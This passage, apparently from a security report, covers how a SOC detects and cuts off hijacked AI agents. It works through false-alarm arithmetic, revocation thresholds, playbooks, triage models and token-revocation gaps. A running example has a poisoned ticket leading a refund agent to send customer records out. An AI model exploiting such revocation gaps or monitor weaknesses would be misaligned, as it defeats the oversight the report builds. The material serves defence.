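| Del Rosario, trained judge | 15 and 15 | Data theft, stolen credentials, backdoors and others | 60.0% | 66.7% |

The tests differ too much to rank the methods, and none of the results in the table comes from a company's normal traffic. Zavrak's detectors learned from labelled examples of attacks, whereas a true baseline learns only from normal behaviour. All the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval came from a single model, while the harmless ones came from eight, so Zavrak warns that his detector may partly have learned to recognise that model's writing style. The detector also classifies a session only after the session has ended, which is too late to interrupt a theft.

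He also found that the detector without access to content scored 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in both the training and the test data, but 0.640 when the tasks were entirely new. It had learned which tools belonged to which task rather than what an attack looks like. Scores on *SafetyDrift*'s data could be misleading in a similar way. Its agents broke the rules in every one of 100 research and communication tasks but in only 3% of debugging tasks, so a detector could do well just by recognising the type of task.

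In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) describes training a language model on about 80,000 examples, of which he estimates 90% concerned attacks. The model answered 74% of a set of multiple-choice security questions correctly, but did badly on actual traces. Asked to label 30 traces as benign, suspicious or malicious, it labelled none benign, so a SOC that treated "suspicious" as an alert would have received an alert for every trace. The model mistook a routine report, in which an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed it, for data theft. Del Rosario attributes the poor performance to the shortage of ordinary work in the training data.

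Liu and colleagues came closest to a production test when they ran their detector at a technology company, on a working system that looks for software vulnerabilities. Testers hid instructions in a configuration file in a public code repository. In one case, the instructions made the agent write its report before running the checks the report was supposed to describe. The detector caught 132 of 140 such disturbances (94.3%). The system normally worked through five stages in a fixed order, and few agents are more regular than that. The researchers do not report the number of false alarms.

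### Why most alerts will be false

Even an accurate detector would mostly raise false alarms, because harmful sessions are rare. Stefan Axelsson described this problem for intrusion detection in his 1999 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and Its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. If an organisation's agents run 10,000 sessions a day and one is harmful, a detector that catches 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise about 100 false alarms a day and at most one correct one.

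- True alerts per day: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- False alerts per day: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- Chance that an alert is right: 0.95 / (0.95 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change the result. For half of all alerts to be real, the detector could raise only 0.95 false alerts a day, a false-positive rate of 0.95 / 9,999, or about 0.01%. The best rate in the table above, 3.3%, would produce about 330 false alerts a day, and Zavrak's 7.1% would produce about 710.

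Test results can hide this, because in a test where half the sessions are harmful, 99% of the same detector's alerts would be right. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors were raised on safe runs. That share would rise wherever harmful runs are rarer than in the test.

Checking every step makes a false alarm more likely in each session. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in nearly 10% of harmless ten-step sessions.

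A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring framework for groups of agents, leaves this trade-off to the user. Requiring two detectors to agree can work better. If each has a 1% false-positive rate and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both flag only 0.01% of harmless sessions. Together they will agree on about 90% of harmful sessions, and almost half of the alerts will be correct. In practice their mistakes are often related, because an unusually complicated ticket can produce both a high count and an odd sequence of calls.

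Showing that a detector is this accurate also takes a lot of data. If it raised no false alarms in 300 harmless sessions, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

OpenAI's figures for its own coding agents suggest that alerts can be this rare. According to IT Brief UK, the company's monitor covered tens of millions of internal runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none of the highest severity. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs, and many of the alerts came from deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff. The company also says the monitor flagged every interaction employees reported independently. But employees report only what they notice, so the share of harmful runs the monitor misses is unknown.

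## Deciding whether an alert should cut off an agent

Most alerts will be false, so a SOC that revoked an agent's access after every alert would mainly interrupt harmless work. But if it waited until it was certain, a real theft would continue. It can often start with a milder response than revocation.

### Responses from mild to severe

| Response | What it stops in the refund agent's case | What it breaks |
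|---|---|---|
| Closer logging | Nothing, but it captures text that the default logs omit | Nothing for customers, though the retailer stores more personal data |
| Limit of two customer records a minute | Nine-tenths of the theft (120 records an hour instead of 1,200) | Tickets that need many look-ups take longer |
| Human approval of each outside email | Any email the reviewer rejects | Customers wait, and hurried reviewers may approve without reading |
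| Removal of the mail tool | Theft by email | Refund confirmations |
| Read-only mode | Emails, refunds and changes, but not the reading of customer records | All refunds |
| Suspension of the agent's identity | New requests under that identity | All thirty copies, if they share the identity |
| Stopping the whole fleet | Every copy, including any that read the same poisoned text | The refund service, until staff take over |

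The right response depends on what has gone wrong. Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells controls for agents, says in IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* that most rogue agents are stuck in a loop and wasting money, not attacking. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage servers, also calls runaway loops the most likely harm, because they need no attacker. Neither source gives counts. The design handles loops with a circuit breaker, which stops the agent after repeated failures or refusals and hands the problem to a person.

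The same design makes human approval harder to abuse. The reviewer sees who asked for the action and why, along with its exact parameters and a preview of its effect. The approval covers that one call and then expires, so an agent couldn't use permission for one email to send another.

Restricting an agent may not be enough if it has sub-agents. The refund agent sends mail through a sub-agent, so removing its own mail tool won't stop the mail if the sub-agent keeps one. *MI9* (2025), a proposed control system for agents, lets a restriction on a parent agent extend to its sub-agents. It also recommends giving the agent a clear reason for the restriction so that it doesn't keep retrying. But a hijacked agent could use a detailed reason to find a way around the block, so it is safer to tell the agent only that the tool is unavailable.

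Some research systems escalate their responses automatically. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes one for agents on supercomputers. The system slows the agent after a minor violation, cuts off shared storage after a moderate one and pauses the job after a severe one. After a critical violation, it ends the job and revokes the credentials. It checked agents once a second and detected each of four kinds of attack in all three trials, typically within half a second. Twelve trials cannot show how often it would interrupt harmless work.

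*AgentCap* (2026) instead gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.8. Each anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, so three in a row reduce it to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses permission to make changes after the second anomaly, and the system isolates it after the third. Each normal action raises the score by 1% of the difference between it and 1.

At that rate, an agent needs 79 normal actions to recover from one anomaly. An attacker who spaced harmful actions at least that far apart would never trigger a restriction. A refusal also counts as an anomaly, so a harmless agent that retried a blocked request three times would end up isolated. The researchers tried 23 settings, and the one legitimate request in each trial stayed authorised, but that is too little data to estimate the rate of false revocations. The score also doesn't account for the disruption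 each restriction would cause.

### The cost threshold

To take costs into account, let *p* be the probability that the alert is right, *C* the cost of a false revocation and *H* the harm that revocation would avoid. *C* includes delayed refunds and the staff time needed to restore the agent. *H* excludes the harm from records that have already gone, because revocation cannot bring them back.

- Expected loss from revoking: (1 − *p*) × *C*
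- Expected loss from leaving the agent alone: *p* × *H*

Revocation is worthwhile when the second loss is larger, *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*. Rearranged, this gives the rule:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a false revocation of the refund agent costs €2,000 and a correct one avoids €50,000 of harm, full revocation is justified only when the alert has more than a 3.8% chance (2,000 / 52,000) of being right. A lone alert from the detector described earlier is right only 0.9% of the time, so it doesn't justify full revocation. Revoking access on that alert would cost the SOC an expected €1,982 and avoid an expected €450 of harm.

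Suspending only outbound mail and bulk reads might cost €100 if the alert is false. If the alert has a 0.9% chance of being real, the suspension is worthwhile if it would prevent at least €11,000 of the €50,000 loss. It would therefore be worthwhile if it prevented €45,000.

| Choice | Cost if the alert is false | Harm avoided if it is right | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend mail and bulk reads, instead of doing nothing | €100 | €45,000 | 0.2% |
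| Revoke all access, instead of doing nothing | €2,000 | €50,000 | 3.8% |
| Revoke all access, instead of only suspending mail and bulk reads | €1,900 more | €5,000 more | 27.5% |

When a partial measure that causes little disruption is available, full revocation adds disruption but prevents only the little harm that remains. The SOC should therefore revoke access fully only if the probability that the alert is real is at least 27.5%, instead of 3.8%.

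These results depend on the estimates. The 0.9% is based on one harmful session a day among 10,000, which is a high rate. If there were one every hundred days, about 0.01% of lone alerts would point to a harmful session, and even the partial suspension would cost more than it saved. *H* is equally uncertain. If the stolen records exposed customers to €500,000 of fraud, the threshold for revocation would fall to 0.4%, and a lone alert would exceed it, though the suspension would still be the better first step.

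Few organisations can calculate these figures precisely, but rough estimates are enough to identify responses that are clearly too severe or too weak. The Australian Signals Directorate advises classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which are close to *H*, *p* and *C*.

Some events need no such estimate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists reasons to revoke an agent's credentials, including a finished task, a leaked credential, a changed model, poisoned memory and an abnormal pattern of calls. When a task has definitely finished, nobody needs the credentials any more, so revoking them does almost no harm. An abnormal pattern shows only that something may be wrong, so the probability still has to pass the threshold.

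### What a second signal adds

A second alert can raise *p* quickly. The calculation is easiest with odds, the number of harmful sessions for each harmless one. Each alert multiplies the odds by the detector's detection rate divided by its false-positive rate, here 0.95 / 0.01 = 95.

- Before any alert: 1 to 9,999
- After one alert: 95 to 9,999, so *p* is about 0.9%
- After a second, independent alert: 9,025 to 9,999, so *p* is about 47%

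At 47%, full revocation passes both its thresholds. If the second detector examines the same session and raises no alert, *p* falls to about 0.05%, which is too low even for the partial suspension.

The jump is much smaller when the detectors make the same mistakes. If the second one also flags 20% of the harmless sessions that the first flagged, its alert multiplies the odds by only 4.75, and *p* reaches 4.3%. That is just above the threshold for full revocation, but far below the 27.5% needed to prefer full revocation to the partial suspension.

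A SOC should therefore combine signals that fail for different reasons. A complicated ticket can trigger alerts about both the number and the order of an agent's calls, but it is unlikely to lead the agent to a decoy customer record, so access to a decoy is a better second signal.

### Government guidance on containment

In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes them as voluntary and based on NIST's existing framework for responding to security incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says organisations should prepare ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, and should also score the severity of incidents and run drills. Inc.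 Russia lists response steps including isolating the affected systems, revoking credentials, rebuilding compromised environments and working out the extent of the damage.

The practices fit the refund agent poorly. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, although they may also apply to companies that use such agents. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. An attacker's hidden prompt counts as an instruction, so the theft would not be a control incident, even though the retailer would need many of the same containment steps.

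In a related criticism, TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices list the model, harness, host and network as places to monitor, but omit identities, OAuth grants and API tokens, through which a deployed agent acts. ExecutiveGov notes that the document refers to a separate report on protecting identity tokens, but that isn't a recommendation that a SOC monitor them. NIST is dealing with agent identity separately, in its concept paper. That paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the programme note for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk scheduled for November.

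The May guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is more useful to the retailer. It recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and monitoring that can pause an agent as well as raise an alert. It also recommends that, by default, agents stop in uncertain situations and refer the problem to a person. The agencies also want agents to keep partly working when one part fails, which supports suspending one tool before suspending the whole agent.

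### A playbook for the refund agent

A SOC has to make most of these choices before an alert arrives. It can write them into a SOAR playbook, like this one for the refund agent.

| Part | What the playbook sets out |
|---|---|
| Conditions | The rule for an external ticket, bulk read and outside mail fires, or two independent detectors flag the same trace |
| Authority | The playbook may suspend mail and bulk reads for one copy. The analyst in charge may revoke the agent's identity. The head of operations may stop all thirty copies |
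| Evidence | The ticket, conversation, agent memory, unsent mail, token IDs and relevant logs |
| Notification | The analyst on duty and the agent's owner at once, and the privacy officer if customer data has left the company |
| Time limit | An analyst reviews the case within 15 minutes. If nobody has decided after 30 minutes, the playbook suspends the agent's identity |
| Restoration | The analyst confirms that the cause is gone, the owner approves the restart, and the agent regains its tools one at a time |

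In the example from the section on fixed rules, the alert arrives at 14:05, when the agent has read 80 records and the sub-agent has sent 60 of them. The playbook first suspends outgoing mail and bulk reads for that copy of the agent and its sub-agent, so the other 20 records stay inside the company. It copies the evidence afterward, because copying first would give the sub-agent time to send more.

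But it has to copy the evidence before anyone restarts the agent. Phipps describes a product that isolates a misbehaving agent and then reboots or regenerates it. A reboot may restore service quickly, but it can erase the conversation that shows which ticket caused the theft.

Someone with the authority to cut off the agent also has to be available. In an alert about attackers' AI tools, CISA urges organisations to name the people who may contain an attack and to make sure that security teams can preserve evidence quickly, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Ben Beath of Avanade, an IT services company, doesn't let an agent go live until it has a named contact for when it breaks. He says in IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* that there is often no real answer to whom to contact. *Authorization Architectures* recommends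 recording an agent's owner and approval thresholds when the organisation registers it, so the playbook could look them up at any hour.

The time limit on a suspension prevents a forgotten case from leaving customers without service or an attacker with partial access. If the suspension were lifted when the limit ran out, an attacker could wait for it to end. The playbook therefore revokes access when nobody responds in time, even though this may cut off a legitimate agent.

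Restoring an agent's access differs from unlocking an employee's account. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a design for company security, distinguishes a challenge, which a user can pass to continue, from a longer-lasting containment. For some containments, the security team may interview the user and their manager before restoring access. Interviewing the refund agent would prove little. The analyst should instead remove the poisoned ticket from the queue and the agent's memory, or the restarted agent may read it again and repeat the theft. Replaying the ticket in a test environment can show whether the fix works.

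The October practices advise confirming containment and getting leadership's approval before agents resume work. They also recommend testing recovery procedures in advance and recording any remaining risk the organisation accepts.

### Automatic action or human approval

The argument for cutting off an agent automatically is speed. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems points out in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline takes an hour. John Harmon of Elastic cites his company's finding that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Both men work for security vendors and are discussing break-ins by outsiders, but a slow decision also gives a company's own agent more time to do harm.

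If the refund agent's €50,000 of harm builds up evenly over an hour, it grows by about €833 a minute, so a 15-minute review of a real theft costs €12,500. Even if the analyst always reaches the right decision, automatic revocation is better than waiting when *p* exceeds 2,000 / 14,500, or about 14%.

But a person may have information that the detector lacks, such as news of a product recall. Phipps compares shutting down a whole system over one agent to closing a factory because one machine is faulty. His company sells a way to stop individual agents, but if thirty copies of the retailer's agent shared an identity, revoking it would cut off all of them.

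Outsiders can also provoke false revocations. Guidance from five national cyber agencies describes attackers who deliberately trip an organisation's usage limits to lock out legitimate users, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*. If a bulk read by one refund agent automatically stopped them all, an attacker could shut down the refund service without stealing anything, by submitting a single ticket that made one agent look up ten customers.

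The retailer can limit this by quarantining the ticket and restricting only the copy of the agent that read it. It can also cap how many copies the playbook may restrict in an hour without approval. But a cap slows the response when poisoned text has reached every copy, so the SOC should call the head of operations as soon as the playbook reaches the cap.

Too many alerts can make human approval less useful. At 15 minutes each, 100 false alerts a day would take 25 hours of analysts' time. An analyst with that workload may approve or dismiss cases without examining them, and then the delay brings little benefit. Unanswered requests are also a risk if the SOC needs approval to stop the agent, because a theft can continue while the request waits. If the agent instead needs approval to send an email, the email isn't sent until someone answers.

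Under the partial suspension, harm builds up at about €83 a minute instead of €833, so a 15-minute review costs €1,250. With these figures, immediate full revocation is better than waiting for the analyst only if *p* exceeds about 60%. Even after two independent alerts, *p* is 47%, so an analyst can check before revoking access fully. The retailer should therefore suspend mail and bulk reads automatically and leave most full revocations to an analyst.

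The Australian Signals Directorate wants a person to approve any action that is hard to undo before the agent takes it. It says that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. The retailer could require approval for every large refund, not just those that follow an alert.

Few organisations say they block agents automatically. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 about what happens when an agent exceeds its scope.

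| Response to an agent that exceeds its scope | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The action requires human approval | 38% |
| The action must be logged | 24% |
| The system blocks the action automatically | 11% |

The Alliance's announcement doesn't explain the remaining 27%. The question was about individual actions, so the 11% is not the share of organisations that automatically revoke an agent's access. Respondents described their own practices, and nobody checked their answers. Token Security, which sells identity controls for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

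The survey's landing page, Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), reports that monitoring is largely periodic (59%). An automatic response cannot act before the next check, so an organisation that reviews its agents once a day gains little from a playbook that runs in seconds. The decision whether to cut agents off automatically matters because many organisations have seen agents exceed their permissions. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations said this had happened, in a separate survey for the security vendor Zenity.

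### Language models that triage alerts

A SOC can reduce its analysts' workload by having a language model read each alert first. The model can collect the related events, compare the agent's actions with its task and recommend whether to close the alert or pass it on. Harmon suggests automating triage this way while people keep control of critical decisions.

Suppose a triage model closes 90% of the false alerts and 5% of the real ones, and its errors are unrelated to the detector's. That leaves 11 of about 101 alerts a day. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each takes less than three hours, and each has about an 8% chance of being real. But the model also closes a real alert about once every three weeks. The SOC can look for these mistakes by having an analyst recheck a random sample of closed alerts.

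A real model may do much worse, as *SafetyDrift*'s judge did in the tests described earlier. Hostile text in the logs can also mislead a triage model. Connor Tabarrok of Equistamp, a safety-evaluation startup, raises this risk for monitors in general in IT Brew's article on rogue agents.

The model's authority should therefore depend on how harmful a mistake would be. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) lets fixed rules block an action or refer it to a person, but treats a language model's judgement of ambiguous cases as a softer signal to combine with other evidence. In the retailer's SOC, the model could raise an alert's priority or start the €100 suspension, but not close a high-severity alert or restore an agent's access. This also fits the Australian Signals Directorate's (2026) July advice that organisations using AI for their own defence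 should start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and keep human oversight of high-impact actions.

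## How access is withdrawn

Suppose the SOC decides at 14:11 to cut off the refund agent, and an analyst disables the agent's account at the identity provider. The provider will issue the agent no more tokens, but the agent still holds its current access token, and the customer database may keep accepting that token for up to an hour.

The delay comes from how services check tokens. Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), short texts that contain the holder's identity, its permissions and the token's expiry time. The identity provider signs each one. A service can verify the signature with the provider's public key, check the expiry time and let the agent in without contacting the provider, so the token can keep working after the account is disabled, until it expires. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) calls this the revocation gap. Entra ID, Microsoft's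 identity provider, mostly applies its access policies only when it issues a token.

### The exposure window

This delay comes on top of the time the SOC has already used:

exposure window = collection time + detection time + decision time + time for the revocation to take effect

The theft began at 14:01, so the first three steps took ten minutes. At 20 records a minute, the agent has read 200 records by 14:11, unless a playbook restricted it sooner. If the agent renewed its access token just before the revocation, the token has 60 minutes left.

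- Waiting for the token to expire: 20 × (10 + 60) = 1,400 records
- Pushing a security event that takes effect in ten seconds: 20 × (10 + 1/6) ≈ 203 records

The pushed event saves nearly 1,200 records. Making it faster would save at most three more, while halving the first ten minutes would save 100. A retailer that relies on expiry should fix revocation before paying for a faster detector, because halving those ten minutes would only cut its loss from 1,400 records to 1,300.

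### Expiry, revocation and introspection

The simplest remedy is a shorter token life. With five-minute tokens, the agent loses access within five minutes of the decision, after at most 300 records, if the identity provider also refuses its refresh token. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) describes how, without a limit, a thief who intercepts a travel-booking agent's token could change flights or add payments days after the session ended.

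RFC 7009 defines a standard revocation request for OAuth. The client, in this case the harness, asks the authorisation server to invalidate a token. If that token is a refresh token, a server that can revoke access tokens should also invalidate those that came from the same grant. This works well for a program logging itself out, but it is less convenient for a SOC because the server accepts the request only from the client that received the token. Analysts normally use the identity provider's administrative controls instead.

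The request also leaves the revocation gap open. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) notes that, according to the standard itself, some servers may detect an invalidation later than others. A database that checks only signatures and expiry times won't detect it at all.

Introspection, defined in RFC 7662, closes the gap by having the service check with the authorisation server whether the token is active. If the customer database checks on every request, it can refuse the refund agent's next look-up, about three seconds after the revocation. But this adds a network exchange to each request. A service can reduce the load by reusing a result for a short time, though reusing it for 30 seconds would let the agent read up to ten more records.

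Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) describe the same trade-off in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*. A token that a service can validate entirely offline is extremely hard or even impossible to revoke, but any central check slows the transaction. They consider the extra delay acceptable in most cases.

### Shared Signals and CAEP

Pushed events let a service keep checking tokens locally and still receive notice of a revocation. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework (SSF) standardises how these events are sent. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines what several of them mean. CAEP covers "human or robotic users", so its scope includes agents.

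For the refund agent, the process would work like this:

1. The identity provider acts as the transmitter. It publishes its signing keys and the types of event it can send.
2. The customer database acts as the receiver. It asks the transmitter for a stream of events, including `session-revoked`.
3. The analyst disables the agent, and the transmitter writes a security event token, a signed message that describes what has happened. The message names a subject, which is the account or session concerned.
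4. The transmitter pushes the message to the receiver. In the alternative arrangement, the receiver polls for new messages, and the time between polls adds to the exposure window.
5. The receiver verifies the signature, stores the event and acknowledges it.
6. The receiver finds the sessions that match the subject and stops accepting their tokens.

This is a simplified event for the refund agent, without its signature:

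```json
{
  "iss": "https://idp.retailer.example/",
  "jti": "event-0042",
  "iat": 1791295862,
  "aud": "https://customers.retailer.example/caep",
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "iss_sub",
    "iss": "https://idp.retailer.example/",
    "sub": "refund-agent"
  },
  "events": {
    "https://schemas.openid.net/secevent/caep/event-type/session-revoked": {
      "event_timestamp": 1791295861,
      "reason_admin": {"en": "Bulk customer read, ticket T-88213"}
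    }
  }
}
```

The `iss` and `aud` fields identify the sender and recipient. The long web address is the event's type, and `event_timestamp` is the moment of revocation, 14:11:01. The subject is the whole identity, so if all thirty copies share it, the event applies to all of them. CAEP also allows a complex subject, which can combine an account with one session.

The theft stops at step 6, but CAEP defines `session-revoked` only as a signal that a session has been revoked, without requiring the receiver to carry out that step. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page says that a receiver "can take appropriate security measures". A buyer therefore has to ask each vendor what its product does when the event arrives, including whether it ends work in progress or only refuses new sessions.

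The OpenID Foundation (2025) announced on 16 September 2025 that SSF and CAEP had received final approval two weeks earlier. Their texts will not change. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a companion document that is still a draft, sets minimum requirements so that products from different vendors work together. It requires one event per message, a particular signature method and, for a revocation, a reason written for administrators.

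A product could comply with the draft and still be unable to cut off an agent. It has to support only one of three uses (session revocation, credential changes and device compliance), so reporting on device compliance alone would be enough. The draft also requires support for only two ways of identifying an event's subject, by email address or by issuer and account name. A receiver that supports only those two may be unable to process an event about the session of a single copy of an agent.

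The OpenID Foundation opened a public review of the draft CAEP Interoperability Profile on 27 July 2026. On 15 September, after feedback, the working group decided to revise the text and restart the reviews, according to the Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). The two reviews and the members' vote together take about three months.

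### Events that arrive but change nothing

An acknowledgement in step 5 doesn't prove that step 6 has happened. Liu, Yu and Zhang tested this on 16 cloud machines, with Keycloak, an open-source identity server, as the transmitter. Two receivers each passed revocations on to four tool gateways. The researchers then blocked the second receiver's path to its gateways and left everything else working.

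In each of 30 rounds, the researchers revoked a session and replayed 225 tool calls. When every path was open, the gateways refused all the calls. When one path was blocked, the second receiver still stored the event and returned a success code, and Keycloak recorded the event as delivered. But the second receiver's four gateways allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, and each call wrote a file or a database row. After the researchers unblocked the path, the gateways again refused all the calls. A repeat on a second set of machines gave the same counts.

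The proportion, just under half, results from the design of the test and does not measure how often such faults occur. The researchers also tried a working agent that could react to refusals. After a normal revocation, it made 31 more calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the event reached the receivers but went no further, the agent made 344 calls. All of them went through, and 145 changed something.

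Polling did not provide an automatic backup, because once the receiver had acknowledged the pushed event, Keycloak no longer listed it as pending for polling to collect. Liu, Yu and Zhang propose counting a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and a separate check has found no further effects during a set period.

The retailer can run a version of the second check in its SIEM by searching for successful calls made with token `tok-5c1` after 14:11:01. Any result would mean that some service or gateway still accepts the token. The search must include the customer database's read log and allow for records that arrive late.

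### Microsoft's continuous access evaluation

Microsoft's Entra ID has such a feature, continuous access evaluation (CAE), which covers programs as well as people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it acts when an administrator disables or deletes a program's account, or when Microsoft's risk detection rates the account as high risk. *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) explains that an administrator can also trigger it by marking the account as compromised.

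CAE for programs applies only to requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to mailboxes, files and other Microsoft 365 data. It excludes managed identities, which are accounts whose credentials Microsoft manages. The developer also has to opt in by requesting a particular field in the token. CAE could stop the refund agent's sub-agent from sending mail through Graph, but not from reading the retailer's own customer database.

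Microsoft describes enforcement for programs as instant but allows up to 15 minutes for events that affect users, such as a disabled account. Graslie, in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, gives the same maximum and says that only location rules take effect almost immediately. In the example, a 15-minute delay would bring the loss to 500 records.

Entra ID also has a newer type of account for AI agents, which the CAE page for programs does not mention. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*, Entra ID checks its policies again when an agent requests a token or an event such as CAE occurs. For an agent that acts under its own identity, the only available response is to block it. These policies do not apply to an agent that uses an API key.

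A SOC should test access withdrawal with its own combination of agent and service before relying on it. In *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, Michev deleted the account of Graph Explorer, a tool for sending requests to Graph, and found that its token still worked. Blocking the signed-in user eventually ended the access. The test involved a person's session, so an agent with its own identity may behave differently.

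Other large companies have adopted the shared standards but may not apply them to agents. The OpenID Foundation names Apple, IBM and Okta as adopters but does not say in its announcement which kinds of account they use the standards for. Keycloak's transmitter was still experimental in the version that Liu, Yu and Zhang used, and they had to write their own software to turn its session events into decisions about an agent's tools.

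### Blocking the agent at other points

If the agent's calls pass through a tool gateway, the SOC can block them there even if the agent's token has not expired. The gateway can refuse all of the agent's calls or only those to `lookup_customer`. South adds that a gateway can accept an agent's token and exchange it for the API key that an older service requires. The agent then never holds the key, so the SOC can block the agent without replacing the key. Blocking at the gateway does not stop calls that bypass it, and where there are several gateways, one may accept calls that another refuses, as in the Keycloak test.

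Disabling the agent's identity prevents new logins and renewals on every system that uses the same identity provider. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends four states for an identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. Suspension suits an investigation because the SOC can reverse it and the audit records survive. Retirement follows if the agent will not return to service. South warns that an identity may keep its registration and trust relationships after revocation, so the organisation also has to remove the identity's permissions from every connected system.

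The number of agents that stop depends partly on whether they share credentials. In Entra ID, an administrator can disable one agent identity without affecting the others. But Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) found that the secrets and certificates belong to a shared template called a blueprint. Replacing a leaked secret therefore affects every agent built from that blueprint.

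API keys often have no expiry date, so they work until someone deletes them at the service that issued them. In a planned rotation, administrators create a new key, move each program to it and then delete the old one. If a key is stolen, they have to delete it first, and every program that shares it fails until it gets a replacement. Some services let administrators revoke credentials more selectively. Since August 2026, administrators of a company's GitHub account have been able to revoke all of a user's credentials of one type, such as personal access tokens, and leave the rest working, according to GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026).

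As a last resort, the SOC can isolate the agent's machine from the network. This works without help from the identity provider or the services, and it cuts the harness off from a remotely hosted model. The SOC should leave the connection to the log collector open, or it will lose the records it needs. Isolation doesn't invalidate any credentials, so a thief with a copy of the token can still use it from another machine. The SOC also can't isolate an agent that runs on a vendor's servers unless the vendor cooperates.

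All these methods act on the agent itself and may leave its sub-agents and queued jobs running.

### Credentials that run out after a number of operations

An expiry time limits how long a revoked agent can keep acting, but the damage also depends on how fast it acts. South therefore proposes credentials that allow only a fixed number of operations, so the possible damage has a known limit even if revocation arrives late.

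*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares this idea with the alternatives. Parakhin, who works for Okta, a company that sells identity systems, gives formulas for the maximum number of operations an agent can carry out after someone revokes its access. He also simulated an agent that performs 100 operations per time step.

| Method | Most operations after revocation | Simulated result |
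|---|---|---|
| Expiry after 60 steps | Rate × token life | 6,000 |
| Check every 23 steps | Rate × (network delay + time between checks) | 2,400 |
| Pushed revocation, with a delay of five steps | Rate × network delay | 500 |
| Limit of 50 operations | The limit | 50 |

The simulated agent works at a constant rate, so these results confirm the arithmetic but are not evidence about real systems. The ranking also changes with the circumstances. In a second simulation of ten slower agents at a bank, pushed revocation allowed about 15 unauthorised operations and a limit of 60 operations per credential allowed about 32.

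A lower limit means more frequent credential renewals. In Parakhin's model, renewals take up 2% of operations when the limit is 50 and 10% when it is 10. The refund agent works slowly enough that this matters little. A credential for 50 look-ups would last 75 minutes on an ordinary day, but only two and a half minutes during the theft.

If the identity provider renews the credential on request, the limit does nothing in the ten minutes before the SOC acts. The agent would still read 200 records, and then up to 50 more. But the unusual number of renewals is a warning. If the provider refused a second renewal within an hour, the theft would end after at most 100 records, before the analyst made a decision. A busy sale could trigger the same refusal, so the retailer would need a quick way to approve an exception.

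Parakhin acknowledges that the 50-operation limit on each credential ignores what the operations do, so an attacker could choose the 50 most damaging ones. A single call that exports the whole customer table counts as one operation. Thirty copies of an agent, each with its own credential, could read 1,500 records at one record per operation. The gateway or the service must keep the count, because a compromised agent could falsify its own. Services that accept the same credential need a shared count, which requires a central check on every operation.

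### What faster revocation costs

| Method | Delay after the decision | Records stolen in total |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry of a 60-minute token | Up to 60 minutes | Up to 1,400 |
| Event that takes 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 500 |
| Expiry of a five-minute token | Up to five minutes | Up to 300 |
| Limit of 50 look-ups | Up to two and a half minutes | Up to 250 |
| Event that takes ten seconds | Ten seconds | 203 |
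| Issuer or gateway check on every request | Until the next request | 200 |

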